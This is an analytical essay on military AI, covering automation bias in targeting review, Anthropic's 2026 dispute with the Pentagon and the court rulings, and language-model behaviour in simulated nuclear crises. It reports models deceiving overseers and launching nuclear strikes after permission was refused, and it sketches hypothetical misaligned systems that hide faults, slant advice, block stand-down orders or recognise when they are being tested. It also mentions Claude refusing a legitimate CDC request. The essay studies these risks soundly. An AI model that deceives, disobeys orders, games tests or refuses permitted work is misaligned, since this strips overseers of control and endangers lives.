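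The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, later examined Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. Not every flight passed near a battery, but if Patriot had mistaken even one in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised as many false alarms as real ones.

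According to MIT Technology Review, the board wrote that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have suited the heavy missile attacks that commanders had prepared for. The board still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it shot down at least eight of the nine missiles. But Breaking Defense reports that two of its 11 launches hit allied aircraft.

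Hawley, who led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant after the accidents, supports part of Khlaaf's case. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". He based this on the Patriot, whose operators could often intervene, so the power to intervene was not enough.

The official response was to give people a larger role. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that an Army Research Laboratory team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. The Defense Science Board supported both proposals. The Army had already added a human step before the F-18 incident, but one mistaken order made it ineffective, which shows why control and expertise have to go together.

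Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot accidents and the Vincennes shootdown to how the armed forces developed and bought the software. It also quotes a US Navy review of a fatal 2017 collision, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators. If Ding is right, blaming a crew's automation bias may excuse the people who gave them a confusing system. Better training would still help, and so would asking operators what they need before the software is finished.

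### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened in 2003, but after a more recent strike, the US military could not establish whether anyone had used AI.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who his brother said was standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with *The Independent*, identified him as the one civilian whose death the Pentagon had acknowledged. The Pentagon had sent his family a letter of condolence.

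In the month of the strikes, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. When the journalists asked about al-Rawi, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

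It is hard to see how both statements could be well founded. If the investigators had checked how officers chose the target, they should have known whether Maven was involved, and if they hadn't, finding no indication of AI is weak evidence that none was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

The case does not prove that AI made a mistake. The software may have played no part in this strike, or it may have identified the car correctly while someone failed to notice a man beside it. The case better supports Khlaaf's worry about accountability. If the military cannot tell whether an approver had a machine's recommendation, it can hardly show that he checked it.

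### What makes review real

Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that officers need training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate recommendations instead of just approving them. How much time they need depends on the target. An officer may recognise a tank in open country in seconds but need hours to establish who lives in a house. Amoroso and colleagues suggest designing software to slow people down when they make the highest-stakes decisions.

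More time helps an officer little unless he has evidence that the software did not use to make its recommendation. He could spend an hour checking a target against the same outdated database the software used and become more confident in a false record. He needs something that could prove the recommendation wrong, such as a recent image or a source with its own access to the facts. He could also record his own view before seeing the software's answer, as participants did in the experiments. This would take time, so an armed force might reserve it for targets that are people or buildings that civilians may be using.

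Officers also need the authority to refuse, and must be able to use it without damaging their careers. Commanders who reward large numbers of approved targets weaken that authority even if the rules leave it intact. A fairer system would require reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that approval was no longer the easier choice. Training could help officers resist what Amoroso and colleagues call selective adherence, accepting advice only when it confirms what they already believe. An officer who expects every young man in a district to be a fighter is unlikely to question software that classifies them as fighters.

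Records of refusals would show whether officers ever use this authority, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether they refuse the right targets. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 recommendations and refuse 50. In the first unit, the software was wrong 50 times, and the officers refused exactly those targets. In the second, it was wrong 200 times, and the officers refused 50 targets at random, including about 10 false ones. Both units approved 95% of recommendations, but the second approved about 190 false targets and the first approved none. To tell the units apart, someone has to find out afterwards which recommendations were right.

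| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Whether software nominated or ranked the target | Whether AI played any part, which remains unknown in al-Rawi's case |
| How long the officer took and what other evidence he opened | Whether he had a fair chance to find an error |
| Each approval or refusal, with reasons | Whether officers use their authority to refuse |
| Later findings about approved and refused targets | What share of false recommendations the officers stopped |

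Some of this information should be easy to collect. Airwars reports that the US agency responsible for satellite intelligence already puts a standard notice on AI-generated products. If that notice stayed attached to a target's file, the military could say whether AI had contributed to a strike. Later findings are harder to obtain, because when an approver refuses a strike, nobody may ever learn whether the refusal was right.

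Marijan wants armed forces to document these decisions in a form that independent reviewers can use, while protecting sensitive operational information. Neither she nor Airwars points to a military that publishes how often its officers refuse AI recommendations, though some may. Secrecy is a reason to withhold individual files, but an outside body with security clearance could read them and publish only the totals. Armed forces could also test human review directly by adding false targets to the queue during exercises, under realistic time pressure, and counting how many the officers refuse.

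## Whether more capable systems would answer the objections

Human review matters less if the software is seldom wrong, so a developer can answer many critics of military AI by promising a better model. Anthropic came close to giving this answer in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The company said its models were not yet good enough for such weapons, but it did not object to them in principle.

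### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

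Amodei's second reason was that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day, and the guardrails they need do not exist yet. A more accurate model might therefore not be enough for Anthropic. But both of his reasons concern present conditions, and someone who thinks it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill would not consider either the real problem.

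Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei fears that AI would be good at this work, because it can assemble scattered records of people's movements, browsing and contacts into a full picture of anyone's life. More capable models would therefore strengthen the company's case against surveillance, even though they would weaken its case against autonomous weapons.

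Amodei supported many other military uses, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but did not mention recommending targets. Within weeks, the press reported that Maven, which then contained Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran.

### The Pentagon's demand

The dispute grew out of contract talks. The Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

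Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other its product as essential.

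The Pentagon did not argue that Claude was ready to choose targets and fire by itself. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth's main complaint was that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Whether the model works is a separate question from who should be able to refuse a military use.

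Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, added practical reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said the last claim referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If they did say this, the worry is understandable, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

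The fear of sabotage was less well founded. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. The limits on use were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

### The designation and the two rulings

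On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. It concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. The court also noted that the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March, after designating it a risk, and that Michael had written "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon remained free to choose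 another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system. The majority held that the person need not be malicious, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the majority found it reasonable to fear loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even if Anthropic never touched the model again.

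Part of the evidence for this fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The California court had considered what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. One refusal shows that a model can decline a legitimate request, but it is weak evidence of how often the military version would do so in combat.

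The model's unreliability also came up in court, as an argument against Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Judge Katsas raised the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Khlaaf says much the same about all such models. If unpredictability is a reason to remove Claude, it seems to be a reason to be wary of ChatGPT and Grok too. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Training a model to refuse less might reduce the risk of a refusal in combat, but it would not make the model's answers more accurate.

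It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's other suppliers accept every lawful use. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. To an outsider, this looks much like the limit Anthropic asked for.

Both rulings still stood in November 2026. The California court's order blocks the wider ban, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit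 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic was still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are broader than the two the California court described.

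### Too unreliable to fire, too unreliable to advise

Khlaaf thinks the argument over Anthropic's limits distracts from a more basic problem. She argues that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias undermines the human review that separates the two. She adds that Anthropic has made proposals for autonomous drone swarms, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about reliability, though the company could reply that research is different from deployment.

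Anthropic's position is consistent only if human review makes a real difference, which depends on the share of the software's errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an army tolerates wrong attacks in at most 1% of the cases its software puts forward. An autonomous weapon must then be wrong at most 1% of the time. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the software can be wrong up to 1% / (1 − *c*) of the time.

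| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest tolerable error rate for the software |
|---|---|
| None (autonomous weapon) | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 98% | 50% |

A model that is wrong 3% of the time would be unfit for an autonomous weapon by this standard, but fit for decision support if reviewers caught more than two-thirds of its errors. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore does not follow from Anthropic's admission alone, though it would follow if reviewers caught almost no errors, because the two standards would then be nearly the same.

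It would also follow if the models were bad enough. Khlaaf says that generative AI often has an accuracy of about 50%. If that were true of targeting, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the errors, and few people would expect a tired analyst to do that. But she does not tie the figure to a test of target recommendations.

The West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, but they could check it against a picture. Nobody has published a comparable result for officers working through a target list, so the burden of proof stays with those who want to rely on such officers to catch errors. Amodei praises the critical judgement of professional troops, but gives no evidence of how well they judge Claude's output.

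Her argument also applies only to some kinds of decision support. A model that summarises maintenance reports may make mistakes that delay a mechanic by an hour. Anthropic could, without contradicting itself, supply the model for that purpose and refuse to let it recommend which people to attack, though the company drew its line elsewhere.

### Capability and reliability

Newer models might pass stricter standards than those of February 2026. But a model's capability, meaning the hardest tasks it can do at all, may improve a great deal while its reliability, meaning how often it does a given task correctly, improves only a little.

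METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, produces figures that help to separate them. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which means the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR regards estimates above that length as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

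The 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, is shorter than the 50% horizon. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. On these estimates, someone who needed the work done correctly four times out of five had no reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.5, although it was the more capable model by the 50% measure.

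These figures do not measure targeting. A programmer can run a program, see that it fails and try again, whereas an officer may find out that a target was wrong only after the strike, if at all. METR's tasks also have a clear test of success, but there may be no agreed answer to whether a man in a photograph belongs to a militia. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for most decisions about force. Longer time horizons are therefore weak evidence that a model is fit to recommend targets, though they may be good evidence that it can do more of an analyst's other work.

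### When reliance grows with accuracy

If a model becomes more reliable at targeting, its users are likely to notice, and they may check it less and use it for more recommendations. In an invented example, an army's first model makes 100 recommendations and is wrong in 10% of them. Reviewers have learned to be suspicious and catch 60% of the errors, so 4 get through. The army then buys a better model that is wrong only 3% of the time. It makes 1,000 recommendations over the same period, and the reviewers, who seldom see a mistake, catch only 10% of the errors, so 27 get through.

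| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 30 |
| Caught by reviewers | 6 | 3 |
| Errors that pass | 4 | 27 |
| Errors that pass, per 100 recommendations | 4 | 2.7 |

The better model is less than a third as likely to be wrong, yet almost seven times as many errors pass review, 27 instead of 4. If the reviewers had still caught 60% of the errors, 12 would have passed, so 8 of the additional errors are due to the larger number of recommendations. The other 15 are due to the reviewers' lower vigilance.

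If the army had kept to 100 recommendations, even inattentive reviewers would have passed only about three errors, fewer than before. Getting back to four errors with 1,000 recommendations and the same poor checking would require a model error rate of about 0.44%.

A defender of the new model can point to the last row. Each recommendation is now less likely to lead to a wrong attack, and an army that was going to attack 1,000 targets anyway would have made about 40 wrong attacks with the old model and its more careful reviewers. This argument fails if the army attacks more targets because the software makes it easy. Maven's reported fivefold rise in processing capacity suggests that armed forces may use such gains partly to increase the number of targets.

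The fall from 60% to 10% is an assumption, and a real decline might be smaller. The cadets' behaviour gives some reason to expect a decline, since they relied more on advice they believed to be well tested. An officer who meets one error in every 33 recommendations, instead of one in ten, also has less practice in recognising errors. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. For example, a reviewer can easily see that the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank, but cannot easily tell that a plausible report is about the wrong man.

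### What improvement would do to each objection

Better models could weaken the unreliability objection considerably. Khlaaf argues that fabricated answers are inherent to probabilistic models and that the models' developers expect the problem to persist. She may be right, but an inherent fault can still become rare. A model that passed the kind of test safety engineers require would meet her standard.

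War makes the test hard to pass, because an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody has trained for. Some errors also come from outside the model. A model given only the old database would have repeated the false record behind the Minab strike, however good its reasoning.

More capable systems would answer only part of the objection to autonomous weapons, because the dignity argument applies even to a weapon that never misidentifies anyone. Anthropic would have no stated reason to keep refusing once its models were reliable and the guardrails existed, and it has offered to help reach that point. Campaigners who welcomed its refusal therefore have reason to be careful about treating the company as an ally.

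The loss-of-control objection may grow stronger, because a more capable system could carry out longer plans and find more ways around its restrictions. Greater reliability at ordinary tasks could add to the danger if it led commanders to give the system more access. A long record of correct target recommendations is weak evidence of how the system would behave with control of a network.

But a capable model may also understand better what its users want, and so make fewer mistakes from reading instructions too literally. Whether this gain outweighs the added risk is unknown, and may depend on whether training and supervision methods improve as quickly as the models do.

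The Pentagon's use of Claude shows how hard that supervision can be. The California court treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk rises when they act with little supervision. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. On the military version, a monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects military secrets and addresses the fear that a company might interfere in a war. But it also means that only the Pentagon can notice if the model misbehaves, and the people who trained it might never find out.

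The Pentagon's fear that Claude would refuse an order is a fear about control. A model that refuses because its developer trained it to is doing what the developer intended but not what the operator wants. Greater capability would not settle that conflict, because a more capable model would only be better at following the developer or the operator, whichever it was trained to favour.

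## Nuclear command and escalation

Nuclear command is the system of sensors, staff and communication links through which a leader learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to the forces. All three objections apply to it, and the stakes are higher than in ordinary targeting because nobody can recall a missile in flight and a leader may have only minutes to decide.

Nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, as Payne notes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). AI is more likely to be used in the work that surrounds those decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for a network that would link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the strategy's aims is to integrate nuclear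 command, control and communications into this network. That would make it harder to keep AI away from everything that leads up to a nuclear decision, though it doesn't mean that a language model will judge missile warnings.

### What could go wrong at each stage

The table gives hypothetical examples. The autonomous systems in it work as their designers intended, but nobody makes the particular choice.

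| Function | Unreliable system | Autonomous system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Reports missiles that do not exist, or misses real ones | Puts nuclear forces on alert by itself | Hides a fault because a repair would interrupt its task |
| Advice to leaders | Mistakes an enemy exercise for preparation for war | Discards options before any person sees them | Slants its advice towards an aim its operators do not share |
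| Planning | Underestimates how many civilians a strike would kill | Changes targets as enemy forces move | Writes plans that make it hard to do without the system |
| Transmission of orders | Delays a real order or accepts a false one | Issues an order when preset conditions are met | Blocks an order to stand down |
| Launch | Fires because of a false signal | Fires when preset conditions are met | Fires, or refuses to fire, against orders |

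The best argument for an automatic launch system is that it might deter an attack, because an enemy could no longer hope that a leader would hesitate to retaliate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a system that nobody can stop will also retaliate after a false alarm.

The examples of misalignment are the most speculative, since they assume a system with aims beyond its immediate task. But such a system could do great harm without access to a weapon, by giving a false warning or slanted advice.

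### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he could not be sure. He later said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the system because it was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of missile engines.

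Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, and he could compare the satellite data with a separate source. Programmers could have built similar checks into the software, such as requiring radar to confirm an attack before the software reported it. But they would have had to expect the satellites to fail, whereas Petrov could doubt the satellite data without knowing what had gone wrong.

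Petrov's story doesn't prove that one man prevented a nuclear war, though people often tell it that way. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors might have doubted him, and nobody knows what they would have done.

One correct refusal also proves little about human judgement in general. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right that night too, but useless in a real attack. The crew of the Vincennes also doubted their computer, and they were wrong. Payne raises a similar problem with the period since 1945. We can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so human restraint may be more fragile than the record suggests.

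Petrov's example may also be a poor guide to how officers would treat a mature AI system. He was suspicious partly because the satellites were new. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence about AI advice comes from simulations in which a language model plays a leader and chooses from a list of actions. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns and could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. It is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

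All five models escalated to some degree, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up 0.1 to 0.2% of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4-Base once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for an attack.

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. They put the agents under stress and gave them conflicting goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some deceived people. Agents also launched nuclear strikes after a superior had refused permission. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, the results show that it can happen but not how often it would in an ordinary crisis.

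Payne, of King's College London, made models play against opponents that could mislead them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the choice.

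In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its choice more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. It typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities in those games, and it won six out of eight. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost them all. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including one in which the enemy seemed about to strike first, so time pressure may not explain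 the whole change.

The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It appears to count every choice ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of those choices are only threats or preparations to attack cities. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that acted at the higher level gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. In the first-strike scenario, models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that chose a nuclear strike was largely following its instructions.

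### A larger test with different results

Models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and the company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

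Payne's result differs partly because it counts games instead of answers. His games averaged about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47). The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in models, prompts and rules, and from playing repeatedly against an opponent.

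Jensen and colleagues also found that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation.

On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account.

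### Error, imitation or misalignment

Calling a model's choice an error requires knowing the right answer, which Jensen and colleagues did not supply because even experts can disagree sharply. Inconsistency is better evidence of unreliability. For DeepSeek's model, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A human adviser might also be torn between two options, but a leader should at least know that the adviser is undecided.

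Models could also escalate because they imitate the text they were trained on. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they back down, and that models learn this emphasis. Payne similarly mentions Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The high rate for GPT-4-Base is consistent with this explanation, since a model without further training largely continues text in familiar ways.

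None of these studies tests the explanation directly, for instance by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without strategic writing. Imitation does not always favour escalation. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

Payne's games are weak evidence of misalignment because his rules and prompts favoured escalation, which looks more like the result of a badly specified task. Xu and colleagues' simulations are stronger evidence because some agents disobeyed a clear order, launching strikes after a superior had refused permission. But the researchers had given the agents conflicting goals, and the agents may have treated the refusal as part of a fictional story.

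None of these simulations can measure how likely an AI adviser is to cause a nuclear war. A real leader can consult allies, use private channels or ask for more information, while a model in a test usually has to pick from a list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make it more cautious or less.

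Payne's simulations are more useful for finding conditions under which a model changes its behaviour than for predicting what it would advise in a real crisis, which they cannot do. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline might have approved it as a cautious adviser, and the simulations show why that test would be inadequate.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some form of this commitment.

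Members of the US Congress proposed a bill in 2023 to deny federal money to AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's research institute HAI. The bill did not become law, but the defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a weaker provision that guides officials without creating a specific ban. The provision states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of orders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

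In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision, but this policy does not bind later administrations.

UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, not just their launch, until states eliminate the weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, but General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding on states. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives the earlier committee vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which is probably the final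 vote.

All the nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against it. The resolution also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on them for deterrence might object to that, so these votes do not prove that the governments want machines in charge.

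On a plain reading, the texts cover these functions:

| Text | Warning | Advice | Planning | Orders | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| US bill, 2023 (not enacted) | No | No | Choice of targets only | No | Yes |
| US defence act for 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision | Yes | Yes |
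| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Yes | Only within nuclear command systems | Only within nuclear command systems | Yes | Yes |

### Why a rule about launch leaves gaps

Suppose software reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation. The president has six minutes to decide, sees no reason to doubt the report and gives the order. Even if no missiles were coming, a human has made the decision, as the US–China statement requires. The software could have issued a false report because it was unreliable, or because it was misaligned and pursuing an aim of its own.

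A rule about launch is still worth having. It bars a machine from starting a nuclear war with nobody able to stop it, and gives someone a last chance to doubt the warning. Governments may also find it easier to accept than a broader rule, because they can promise to keep the final decision with a human without revealing how the rest of their command system works.

The same rule would be difficult to apply to early warning. A person can refuse to launch a missile, but nobody could track missiles without computers or personally check every satellite signal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore proposes safeguards such as independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software, including for systems that support nuclear command but don't launch weapons.

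Warning systems also need separate sources of evidence. The United States already seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as ground-based radar and satellites that detect heat. If one AI program combined their data before an officer saw either, a single error could look like two independent confirmations.

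## What human control and testing can do for each objection

Nearly everyone in these debates asks for human control and thorough testing, but for different purposes. Control can mean catching the software's errors, choosing whom to attack, or stopping a system that may work around attempts to stop it. Testing could largely settle whether targeting software is accurate enough. But no test result would persuade someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill, and a capable model might pass a test only because it detected that it was being tested.

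### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had already promised that its weapons would stay under human control, and the group wanted to know what the promise covered. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude people who are in control only in the sense that they press a button whenever a screen prompts them to. Amoroso and colleagues point out that this distinction between meaningful and perfunctory control applies equally to decision support.

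The phrase "meaningful human control" does not say how much control is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a weapon tracks a commander's wish to spare civilians only if it stops an attack when civilians come into view. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise that they are answerable for the result.

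Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack. A weapon that reliably spared civilians, launched by an officer who understood it and accepted responsibility, could be under meaningful human control even though nobody chose whom it killed. Asaro would reject that conclusion. An officer who approves every name on a list, however, may fail both conditions if he cannot tell which names are wrong and does not understand how the software chose them.

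The account fits the loss-of-control objection well, because a misaligned system does not track its operators' reasons. But it leaves open whose reasons matter when a developer and a commander disagree, as the Pentagon feared might happen with Claude. Tracking is also hard to verify, since a system may respond to the right facts in every situation tested and ignore them in a new one.

### The Pentagon's directive

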